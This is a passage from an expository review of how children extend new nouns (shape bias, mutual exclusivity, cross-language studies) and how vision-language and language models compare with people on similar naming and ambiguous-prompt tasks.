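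P(same) = (1 + α/10) ÷ (1 + α).

The formula works as if the child had seen α imaginary daxes, spread evenly over the ten values, as well as the real one. If she has learned from earlier categories that α is 0.1 for shape, the real dax outweighs the imaginary ones, and she gives the next dax a probability of 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92, of being a cube. If α is 10 for colour, the imaginary daxes outweigh the real one, and she gives the next dax a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18, of being red, which is not much more than the 0.10 she would have given before seeing any dax.

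The same numbers determine the choice between a blue cube and a red sphere. A dax will be a blue cube with probability 0.92 × 0.09, or about 0.083, and a red sphere with probability 0.009 × 0.18, or about 0.0016. The blue cube is about 50 times more likely, although the child has seen only one dax and it fits the shape rule and the colour rule equally well.

A child needs few examples to learn these values of α. Suppose the child is deciding only between α = 0.1 and α = 10, keeps β even, and starts with no preference. In the 2002 training, each of the four pairs matched in shape and differed in texture. A match has probability 0.92 if α is 0.1 and 0.18 if α is 10, so four matches favour the low value for shape by about 650 to 1. A mismatch has probability 0.08 if α is 0.1 and 0.82 if α is 10, so four mismatches favour the high value for texture by 10,000 to 1. A learner who considers every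 possible α ends up less certain, because neighbouring values predict nearly the same thing, but the example shows how eight objects could be enough. When Kemp and colleagues gave the full model a coded version of the training objects, it favoured the shape match for both taught and new categories, and slightly more for taught ones, as the children had.

The model also predicts that, if a teacher can show only a fixed number of objects, the best way to teach a shape bias is to show two from each of as many categories as possible. With only one object per category, the learner can't find out whether members of a category are alike. With 32 objects from each of two categories, she learns those two very well but gets little evidence about categories in general.

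Another prediction is that learners can sometimes be surer of the general pattern than of any particular case. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and gets two different colours from 22 of them. The learner can't say much about the mix in any one bag, but can be fairly confident that most bags are mixed. This differs from Smith's account, in which children first learn about particular categories and then generalize across them. It also means that a belief that appears very early in life is not necessarily innate, since the child may have learned it quickly from many examples that were each weak evidence.

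The model of Kemp and colleagues starts with some knowledge built in. It treats a shape it has never encountered as a kind of shape, and it keeps separate counts for shape, colour and texture. Smith and colleagues mention simulations in which learning categories helped to separate such dimensions, so this starting knowledge might also be learnable. The model explains where an inductive bias can come from, with the child using the words she has already learned to infer what to expect of the next one. As Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006) write in *Learning Overhypotheses*, "learning an overhypothesis amounts to learning a prior distribution".

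A preference for shape would be a mistake with milk or sand, so children also need to learn when to use it. An extended version of the model sorts categories into broad kinds and learns a separate α and β for each kind, without being given the number of kinds. After seeing two categories of solid object and two of non-solid substance, it extended new names by shape for solids and by material for substances. Eliana Colunga and Smith got a similar result in 2005 with a neural network trained on the features of 300 nouns that two-year-olds commonly know. Researchers have since looked for overhypotheses in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

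Children can also learn preferences that depend on the kind of object. Jones and Smith taught young children to extend names by shape and texture for objects with eyes, and by shape alone for objects without them. Some preferences are harder to teach than others. Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of toddlers an early shape bias and another an early material bias, but only the shape bias developed. Kemp and colleagues point out that more training might also have produced the material bias.

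### Children who learn other languages

If children get their default from the words they learn, it should vary with the language. English separates count nouns from mass nouns, a division that mostly matches the one between solid objects and substances. Japanese has no such division, but its speakers must choose between two verbs when they say where something is, *iru* for animate things and *aru* for inanimate ones. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida therefore predict that English learners will distinguish earlier and more sharply between solids and substances, and Japanese learners between things with eyes and things without. Experiments have found both differences. In one, Hanako Yoshida and Smith showed children an object with protrusions that could be legs or wires. Japanese-speaking children were more likely to see legs and to extend the object's name only to things that matched it in several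 properties. English-speaking children were more likely to see wires and extend the name by shape.

Comparisons like these can't separate language from everything else that differs between Japan and the United States. Yoshida and Smith therefore spent four weeks teaching monolingual Japanese children artificial cues that worked like the English count and mass markers. Afterwards, these children were better than a comparison group at extending names by shape for solid things and by material for non-solid ones. The advantage remained with new things and when the experimenter left out the cues, so learning the cues had strengthened the link between solidity and shape, and the cues weren't just acting as a signal during the test.

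The idea that vocabulary explains the bias is harder to reconcile with the evidence from Spanish. Hahn and Cantrell found in 2012 that children learning only Spanish have a weaker shape bias than children learning only English, and develop it more slowly. As Smith's theory would predict, their English learners also used more names for shape-based categories, although the two groups had vocabularies of similar size. But when Russell, Schonberg and Barreiro asked small groups of adults to rate the things named on standard checklists of early words, names for things of similar shape were the most common type in both languages. So the difference does not seem to come from a shortage of such words in early Spanish, though it might come from which of them children learn first.

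Grammar may also influence whether children prefer shape. A Spanish speaker can call a block of wood *un bloque* ("a block") or *una madera* ("a wood"), and many more Spanish nouns than English ones can appear in both count and mass phrases. The noun alone is therefore a less reliable guide to whether shape matters in Spanish than in English, and the words around it are more useful. Colunga, Smith and Gasser tested this by calling a solid object either "a dugo" or "some dugo", or the Spanish equivalent. The wording affected Spanish-speaking children's choices more than English-speaking children's. When Spanish speakers heard the equivalent of "some dugo", they attended to material even though the object was solid.

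Speakers of Mandarin, which also lacks a count–mass distinction, tend to go by shape less than English speakers do. Researchers once took such differences as evidence that grammar affects how people think about objects. *The origins of the shape bias* (Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reviews two findings that make this unlikely. Mandarin and English speakers distinguish objects from substances in the same way when the task does not involve words. And people who speak both languages show a shape bias when tested in English but not in Mandarin, though they presumably have the same concept of an object in both sessions. A simpler explanation is that English listeners can tell from "a dax" that the word names an object, while the Mandarin phrase leaves open whether it names the object or the stuff it is made of.

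Together, these studies are decent evidence that language affects how people extend new nouns, although the meta-analysis of the shape bias found no reliable difference between language groups. Most of the comparisons involve only two languages, and researchers taught children new grammatical cues in only one of the studies, the training study with Japanese children.

### The Tsimane' of Bolivia

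The objects around a child might influence the shape bias, as well as the words the child learns. A cup needs a certain shape but can be almost any colour, so shape is a very good guide to what counts as a cup. Shape is less reliable for fruit, leaves and rocks, where colour and material can matter just as much. Children in industrial societies see far more manufactured things than most children in history have, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggested that this strengthens their shape bias. To test this, they compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live by small-scale farming. In a single trial, each participant saw a new object, such as an arch covered in blue yarn, and chose between a shape match, a material match and a colour match.

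| Group | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 US children | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 37 Tsimane' children | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| 144 US adults | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 39 Tsimane' adults | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The Tsimane' children's choices look close to guessing, so the researchers checked whether they had understood the task. They ran it again with other children and replaced one of the options with an object that had nothing in common with the named one. Only 7% to 10% of the children chose that object. When the alternative to shape was material, 64% chose material, and when it was colour, 57% chose colour. The children did have ideas about what the word might mean, but they chose material or colour more often than shape. During piloting, the researchers' interpreters had likewise found the instructions straightforward but didn't agree that the object with the same shape had to be the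 right answer.

The difference between the populations is large. In the statistical model, the odds of choosing by shape were about 3.4 times as high for Americans as for the Tsimane'. But the study doesn't show that the Tsimane' have no shape bias. Tsimane' adults chose the shape match more often than the one-third expected from guessing, though not reliably. The Tsimane' also use canoes, machetes and shotguns, whose names presumably depend on function and hence on shape. The test objects were odd things made of yarn, foam and crepe paper, and participants could not handle them. The US adults also took part online and saw only photographs, which may have made material less noticeable.

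The grammar could have contributed too. The interpreters put the Tsimane' word for "one" before the new name to show that it referred to an object, but many Tsimane' speakers also accept that word with substances. Some participants may have thought the name meant yarn or foam. Even if the difference is real, the study can't show whether it comes from the objects people live with, the words in their language or the things they usually talk about, because the researchers didn't measure any of these. The study also didn't observe the bias forming, because the children were on average between five and seven years old.

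### Attention or a clue to kind

Researchers broadly agree that children learn to use shape, but disagree about what they learn. Smith, Samuelson and Colunga have developed the *attentional account*, in which children repeatedly hear a noun while looking at things of the same shape, until hearing any noun automatically draws their attention to shape, without their needing any belief about why shape matters. Paul Bloom, Ellen Markman, Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman defend versions of the *conceptual account*, in which children take a noun to name a kind of thing and use shape because it is usually a good clue to kind. Both accounts predict that a child who hears "a dax" for a plain solid cube will pick another cube, so researchers can't use the basic experiment to decide between them.

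The two accounts differ more clearly about information that doesn't change what the child sees. If shape is a clue to kind, children should give it less weight when they are told something about the object that makes shape less relevant. Booth and Waxman's experiment, in which a story about an object mattered more than whether it had eyes, supports this prediction. So do Cimpian and Markman's results with pictures of clocks and shoes, in which children chose an object from the same everyday category over one with the same shape. However, the attentional account can accommodate the story's effect because it treats other words as cues too. Children often hear "hungry" and "happy" when people talk about animals, so these words could direct their attention to the properties that matter for animals without any reasoning about kinds.

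If a noun works by directing attention, distractions should affect children's choices. In 1992 Smith, Jones and Landau described objects of different colours with either a noun phrase ("a riff") or an adjective phrase ("a riff one"). When the colours were dull, children chose by shape with both phrases. When the objects were a glittery silver-gold, children still chose by shape for the noun but switched to colour for the adjective. Under a spotlight, they often chose the glittery objects by colour even for the noun. A spotlight is not evidence that "riff" means a colour, so the result is consistent with nouns and bright lights competing for children's attention.

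A defender of the conceptual account could reply that the children knew what nouns usually mean but the spotlight distracted them from using that knowledge. Samuelson, Schutte and Horst (2009), in *The Dynamic Nature of Knowledge*, object that whenever children fail a task, someone can say they had the knowledge and the task failed to bring it out. The objection is fair, but the attentional account has a similar weakness if any word in a story can count as a cue after the fact.

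*Beyond the Shape of Things* reports a more recent experiment in which infants learned to extend nouns by what objects do, so children don't start with shape simply because function is too difficult an idea for them. The paper suggests that shape comes first because it is easier to perceive. A child can see an object's shape immediately and for as long as she looks, but usually has to handle the object to discover its function. Many early nouns, such as "spoon", also name objects that share both a shape and a function, so a child who goes by shape will seldom be wrong. This explanation is compatible with either account.

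Smith, Colunga and Yoshida argue that the dispute comes partly from confusing levels of explanation. Hunger and hormone levels can both explain why someone eats a cookie, and "the child assumes that nouns name kinds" might likewise be a summary of what a trained system of attention does. They add that children's choices between objects can never settle the dispute, because even a child with concepts needs attention to use them, so attention plus concepts can explain anything that attention alone can. They would rather measure attention directly, for instance by testing whether "This is a dax" helps a child spot an odd shape in a crowded display faster than an odd texture. Such a result would show that nouns direct attention, but not whether a belief about kinds causes the effect. *How children generalize novel nouns*, an eye-tracking study from 2024, still describes researchers as agreeing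 that the shape bias exists but explaining it in different ways.

The children who trained without names may offer the best chance of telling the two accounts apart. They saw four pairs of objects that matched in shape, but did not go on to favour shape with new objects. The attentional account predicts this, because it holds that children learn to attend to shape when they hear a noun, and these children had heard none. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts the opposite, as long as the children realised that each pair formed a category. The children may not have realised this, since "here is one, here is another" does little to make that clear.

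Kemp and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could make it clearer that two objects belong together, without naming them, by saying of each pair, "they are both the same kind of thing". If children then extended new names by shape, that would support the conceptual account, which holds that a shared name is just one of several ways to learn that two things belong together. If they still chose at random, that would favour the attentional account, but less decisively, because a 17-month-old may not understand what "the same kind of thing" means.

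## New names for new objects: vision-language models compared with people

Researchers can give a vision-language model (a language model that takes in pictures as well as text) almost the same naming task they give a child, with pictures or descriptions in place of toys. The model learns the name in context, so any preference for shape or colour comes from its earlier training or from how the researchers present the examples.

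### Shape or colour, in pictures and in words

Allen and colleagues photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours, so no model could have seen the pictures in training. They tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model with three designs. In the one-category design, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour under one name, then answered yes or no to whether the name applied to a new object that matched them only in shape or only in colour. In the two-category design, with daxes and feps, it had to name a conflict item. In the odd-one-out design, which used no names, the model saw three to six objects, one with a unique shape and one with a unique colour, and picked the one that didn't match the others. A model that picks the only sphere among cubes is grouping by shape.

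The researchers ran each design with photographs and again with descriptions such as "a red cube". Overall, the models favoured shape, usually more strongly with photographs. After allowing for the type of task, the published test statistics imply that switching between text and pictures explains about 16% of the remaining variation in one model's answers, 9% in another's and less than 1% in the third's. In the odd-one-out design, GPT-4o and Claude favoured shape more strongly with text, but the difference was statistically reliable only for Claude.

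All three models also gave more weight to shape after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same description with colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat word order as a hint about which feature matters. A photograph of a red cube shows its colour whether or not colour matters, but a writer chooses what to mention, and people sometimes put the most informative adjective first. Using word order as a hint would resemble how children use a speaker's choice of words to work out what a new word means.

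The researchers didn't test this explanation. The models may give extra weight to whatever comes first, without any inference about the writer. Researchers could check this by telling the model that a computer had ordered the features randomly, then seeing whether the effect disappears. Word order may also explain part of the difference between text and pictures, because the main comparison used ordinary phrases like "a red cube", which put the colour first.

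When the objects in the one-category design were described in text, GPT-4o and Claude rejected both the shape matches and the colour matches. This gives a score of zero on the study's measure, the proportion of shape choices minus the proportion of colour choices, and a model that accepts both kinds of match gets the same score. Rejecting both is defensible, because three red cubes are some evidence that the name covers only red cubes. Three cubes picked at random from a set with four equally common colours would all be red only one time in 64. Cimpian and Markman found that preschoolers can be just as cautious when they are allowed to answer "none of these".

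The models have probably also been trained on text about the shape bias. Developers use the sort of text that reports the 1988 experiment and its many successors, and "dax" is a common word in those reports. With new photographs, a model cannot recall the pictures, but it could still recall that people in such experiments choose by shape. Recall is probably not the whole explanation, because a model that only repeated the textbook result would not be expected to change its answer with the word order. Still, a fairer test would use unfamiliar words and a pair of features that psychologists have not compared.

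### How far a new name stretches

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, asked how much an object can change before people and models stop using its new name. They used image generators to make pictures of 90 objects. Thirty were familiar things such as a chair, 30 were combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing real. They gave every object a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for the chair. They then altered each object in 11 ways, such as shifting its colour, replacing its texture, bending its outline or removing its parts. They applied each alteration in up to 20 cumulative steps, which produced 19,176 images.

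For pairs made up of an original object and an altered version, five models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that both could have the new name. The models were Qwen-2 VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty adults answered the same question about 800 of the pairs, with three people rating each pair.

People's ratings and the models' ratings depended on largely the same changes. Adding or removing parts and deforming the outline lowered the ratings most, while shifting the colour usually had little effect. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of 56 combinations of type and amount of change, then compared people's ranking of the combinations with each model's. The rank correlation ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement.

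However, the models gave much higher ratings than people did, which a rank correlation does not measure. By the tenth step, people's average ratings for objects with removed parts or deformed outlines had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), but most models' averages were still between 4 and 6. A model that added two points to every human rating would correlate perfectly with people but accept many objects that people rejected. Agreement was also weaker within a single type of change. For deformed outlines alone, the correlation was 0.79 for Idefics-3 but only 0.40 for Gemini, though each correlation was calculated from just eight averages.

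These results are weaker evidence of a shape bias than the results with blocks. A conflict item sets colour directly against shape, but here a step of colour change may not be equal to a step of shape change. An object that has lost most of its parts has changed far more than one with a new tint, so even a learner with no shape bias might be less willing to give it the same name. The images also had errors, with the wrong change or an unwanted extra one in 18 of the 100 pairs that the researchers checked by hand.

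Some of the models' leniency may come from a general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed Qwen-2 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same new name. Its most common answer was 3, but it answered 6 ("agree") 30% of the time. The human participants had seen five such pairs as attention checks, and all of them disagreed every time. Qwen-2's high ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that it had learned a broad meaning for the word. The researchers did not run this check on the other four models.

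By the last step, people also rated altered versions of the wholly new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues connect this with *psychological essentialism*, the idea that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A horse without a leg is still a horse, but people can judge an object nobody has seen before only by its appearance. The models seem to have relied mostly on visual resemblance for both kinds of object.

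In another test, the models had to produce the name. Each saw an original object captioned with its new name, among four other captioned pictures, and then completed the caption of an altered version of the object. All five models used the new names least for familiar objects and most for wholly new ones. GPT-4o mini had an especially strong preference for the ordinary names. The researchers compare this resistance to mutual exclusivity. But "chair" is a correct caption for a picture of a chair, and no people took this test, so the test does not show that the models resist new names more than adults do.

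The results also depend on the kind of question. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched people's best, but they were the least consistent with the names it produced (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.86 for Gemini). Children's answers depend on whether they must choose between objects or can accept both, so agreement between people and a model on one kind of question may not hold for another.

### Finding the object without a name

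The test with the ball and the whisk measures mutual exclusivity more directly. In it, children usually match a new word to the object they have no name for. According to *Deep daxes* (2020), standard neural networks tended to do the opposite, connecting new words with familiar objects even when this made them worse at the task. The paper's experiments produced mutual exclusivity by changing how a network learned and how it chose among the objects in view.

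*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models with computer-generated scenes of toys and invented objects in ordinary rooms. The model had to mark a location in answer to "Where is the dax?" The table converts the paper's scores into the percentage of answers that landed on the new object, out of all those that landed on a new or familiar object. It covers only cases in which the model had recognised the familiar objects.

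| Model | One familiar object, one new | Two familiar objects, one new |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

Only CogVLM was well above guessing in both kinds of scene. Thai and colleagues emphasise that performance fell sharply when they added a second familiar object, by an average of 0.46 on their scale from −1 to 1. But a guessing model's score would have dropped by 0.33, because the scene contained two wrong objects instead of one. Most of the fall therefore doesn't show that the models had lost a preference. Gemini's figures are also hard to interpret, because it marked no location for nearly 90% of the new words.

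All the models did better when the prompt listed what was in the scene, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list helps because it shows that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which a child has to infer for herself. Most of these models were designed specifically to locate objects in pictures, so their weak results may not apply to newer, more general models.

Models that learn from speech have given more positive results. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) reports a consistent preference for new objects in a network trained to match spoken words with pictures. The preference was strongest early in training, whereas in children the effect grows with age. It was also strongest when the network started with more knowledge, especially visual knowledge.

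In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025), Oneată, Nortje and colleagues used an improved version to study bilingual learning. They trained networks on spoken names for 13 kinds of object in English, French, Dutch or two of these languages. They then played a word for one of 19 new kinds and showed a picture of that object beside a picture of a familiar one. The networks trained on one language chose the new object 66% to 68% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

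Adding a second language lowered this figure by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, adding Dutch raised the French network's figure from 67.6% to 69.4%. These differences are small relative to the standard errors of the averages, which were between 0.9 and 2.1 points. The researchers also ran 18 statistical tests across three network sizes, and nine showed significant differences. The paper describes these nine as showing a *stronger* bias in the bilingual networks, but this conflicts with its other results and is probably a slip for "weaker". Studies of bilingual children are similarly inconsistent, with a weaker effect on average but not in every experiment.

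The networks behaved somewhat like children, but probably for different reasons. A network represents each word and picture as a point in a high-dimensional space, and matches a word to the picture whose point is closer. Training spreads the familiar kinds of object across the space, each in its own tight cluster. New words and new pictures tend to land in the gaps between clusters, so a new word is usually closer to a new picture than to a familiar one. Matching them this way doesn't require a belief that each thing has only one name, or any reasoning about what the speaker would have said.

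Oneată and colleagues suggest that training a network on two languages brings its representations of familiar pictures closer together, which makes new pictures easier to confuse with them. For bilingual children, the usual explanation is that they often hear two names for one thing. If both explanations are right, children and networks show a similar pattern of choices for unrelated reasons, and researchers could not have discovered this from the choices alone.

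### Children and models on the same tasks

Tür and colleagues' human participants were all adults, and Allen and colleagues tested only models. Adults are not a safe substitute for children. They are more likely than young children to name a device by what it does, and they search for rules differently. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children with an average age of about nine and 50 adults tried to discover hidden rules by running their own tests. The children ran more elaborate tests and guessed considerably more complex rules than the adults did.

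Psychologists have used a *blicket detector* to compare how children and adults choose between rules. This machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. It can follow an "either" rule, where any blicket turns it on, or a "both" rule, where it needs two blickets together. Alison Gopnik and colleagues first showed people evidence for one of these rules, then gave them ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds used the "both" rule when the earlier evidence supported it, but adults tended to stay with "either".

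GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, gave language models a text version of this experiment and compared their answers with the earlier data from children and adults. Most of the models answered like the adults. When the models could experiment for themselves, they stopped sooner if the rule was "either" than if it was "both", whereas children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) averaged about 12.4 actions under each rule. A program that always chose the most informative test found each rule in about the same number of steps, so the "both" rule is not inherently harder to discover.

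GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up this preference from text written mostly by adults, but they did not examine the training data. They also warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms. Other comparisons give less reason to think that models generally inherit adults' habits. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler, learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely, but people typically adjust too little. Most models did not make this error, and they followed the stated rules more strictly than people did. Bazigaran and Sohn's *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* found a similar difference with sets of numbers. People could generalize from a single example, using either a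 rule or a looser sense of similarity, while the models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

The preference for "either" rules also depends on the model and the procedure. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six models choose their own tests of a machine with four objects. They called the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would be less likely to recognise the task. The table shows how often each group identified both the rule and the right objects.

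| Participant | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

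Every model did better with the "either" rule, but the difference was almost zero for GPT-5, which also did better than the average adult. Three years earlier, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reported that language models struggled to work out how the machine operated, even when given the results of children's own tests.

Adults also did better when they chose their own tests. Another 102 adults only watched someone else's tests, and under the "both" rule 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose. The contrast between open-minded children and rigid adults may therefore be partly due to experiments in which adults could only watch. Samiei and colleagues compared their results with earlier data from children but did not test any children.

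*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct comparison of children and models, gave vision-language models multiple-choice questions from six tasks and compared their answers with those of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. More capable models matched children more closely in which tasks were hard, but the match on individual questions was modest. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes more like those of lower-scoring children, who were often younger. That doesn't mean a small model is like a young child, since any two weak learners may choose the same tempting wrong answers. The tasks included a test of known vocabulary, but none asked children to extend a new word, so the study can't show whether children and models share a default for naming.

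A model and a child may get the same result on a task by following different rules. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed a puzzle in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys. An experimenter had told them that the colours should match, and the red key did open the red box, but the true rule was that the number on the key had to equal the number of shapes on the box. Of the children, 66% opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes, so many must have succeeded by trial and error or with a partial rule.

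The researchers also had language models write possible rules as short computer programs and revise them after each attempt. DeepSeek V3.2 opened all the boxes without discovering the number rule, even with a full description of every box. Most of the successful children didn't discover the rule either. Qin and colleagues say, however, that they do not regard this system as a model of how children think.

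## What language models prefer when a prompt is ambiguous

A few short reviews can present a language model with the same problem as the red cubes and blue spheres. In the invented prompt below, based on Si and colleagues' design, every positive review is about a film and every negative one about a restaurant.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A moving film with a superb cast. | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 0 |
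| I laughed from the first scene to the last. | 1 |
| Greasy food at silly prices. | 0 |
| The best noodles I have eaten all year. | ? |

The last review is a conflict item. A model that goes by sentiment labels it 1 because it is positive, while a model that goes by topic labels it 0 because it is about a restaurant. On items like this, the labels from one version of GPT-3 matched sentiment 92.4% of the time and topic the other 7.6%. This rate of agreement with a given feature is called *h*-accuracy.

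### What GPT-3 followed

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran their experiments on two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since replaced: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which also had instruction tuning. The four tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews, judging whether online comments are toxic, natural language inference, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each task, the researchers set the standard feature, the one the dataset was built for, against several alternatives. The table shows how often each model followed the standard feature, averaged over three sets of 16-example prompts.

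| Standard feature | Alternative | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Length | 47.7% | 72.7% |
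| Answer to the question | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Answer to the question | First word of the question | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Toxicity | Gender mentioned | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

Both models almost always chose sentiment over length or punctuation. They chose sentiment over topic less often, and only the instruction-tuned model clearly preferred sentiment to topic.

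The two models differed most on tasks with a pair of texts. In the inference task, word overlap means that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. "The cat chased the dog" overlaps completely with "The dog chased the cat" but does not follow from it. When overlap and meaning disagreed, the base model followed overlap 69.5% of the time. It followed genre (for example, whether the sentences came from government documents or fiction) even more often, but had almost no preference between meaning and length. The instruction-tuned model favoured meaning in all of these comparisons. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. If so, the model had learned which questions people usually ask about pairs of sentences, and might not favour meaning over surface cues in an unfamiliar task.

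Si and colleagues saw no clear preference on toxicity, although the base model leaned towards capital letters and length. The models may have scored near 50% because they couldn't learn toxicity from so few examples, rather than because they were indifferent. Even when the researchers changed half the examples so that only toxicity fitted all the labels, the instruction-tuned model followed toxicity on only 57.5% of conflict items, and the base model on 51.1%. If the models couldn't learn toxicity, the experiment is weak evidence of what they prefer.

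### Steering a model with the prompt

Si and colleagues tried four ways of making a model follow a chosen feature. The first was to replace the digit labels with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long". The second was to put an instruction describing the feature at the top of the prompt. The third was to add an explanation before each example's label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark". The fourth was to replace half the examples with conflict items labelled according to the chosen feature, so that the other rule no longer fitted. The table shows the average change in percentage points. The columns for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

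| Change to the prompt | Base model, towards standard feature | Tuned model, towards standard feature | Base model, towards alternative | Tuned model, towards alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Deciding examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

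Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well on the tuned model. Adding examples that the unwanted rule gets wrong often helped no more than a hint, although no other change makes that rule fail within the prompt.

The results behind these averages vary greatly between features. The next table shows how often the tuned model followed each alternative feature when the researchers steered towards it.

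| Alternative feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Deciding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a review | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Negation words | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Word overlap (inference task) | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

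Label words raised the score for genre by 66.8 points. An instruction lowered the score for word overlap by 3.8 points, even though it explicitly told the model to check whether all the words in the second sentence appeared in the first.

Si and colleagues concluded that steering works best when the model has only a weak preference or already favours the intended feature. "Best" here refers to how reliably the model follows the intended feature after steering, not how much steering changes its behaviour. The tuned model changed more on average when steered towards the alternatives, because it started out following them less often, but it still followed them less reliably than it followed the standard features.

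Review topic is an exception. The tuned model had a very strong default against it, but three of the four changes to the prompt almost completely reversed that default. The model's default against word overlap was much weaker, yet no change made it follow overlap more than 52% of the time. The type of feature therefore seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the default. Topic and genre concern what a text is about, while overlap and punctuation concern its form. Si and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising features like overlap. Since no change got the model to follow overlap or punctuation much more than half the time, the experiment can't rule out that the model was unable to use them.

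The comparison of label words is also slightly unfair. The genre labels, "government" and "fiction", describe the texts, while the overlap labels were "yes" and "no" after the single word "Overlap?", which is easy to misunderstand. When the alternative feature was the first word of a question, the labels "be" and "do" raised the tuned model's score from 20.3% to 99.9%, while an instruction lowered it to 16.5%. So a prompt can steer a model towards a feature of form, at least when the label nearly repeats the word the model has to look for.

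### People and models with the same unclear instructions

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. Each sentence in the prompts had two features, either of which could determine whether its label was X or Y. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. In other sentences, the two features were the mention of a religious leader and the gender of a pronoun, or the presence of a proper noun and a negation.

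In the first experiment, each prompt contained two labelled sentences that fitted both features, followed by a conflict item. Only some prompts named the relevant feature. When the prompt named it, people got every answer right in five of the six tasks. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, but the other models did much worse. These included large models without training on human feedback and small models with it, so neither size nor this training was enough on its own.

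When the prompt did not name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. But people scored 100% when the feature was negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike models, have an inductive bias that makes negation especially noticeable. The result is tentative because fewer than ten people took each version of the test, although eight people guessing would all be right only once in 256 tries. The proper-noun task can help check this explanation because it uses the same kind of sentence, and people who go by negation there should get nearly every conflict item wrong.

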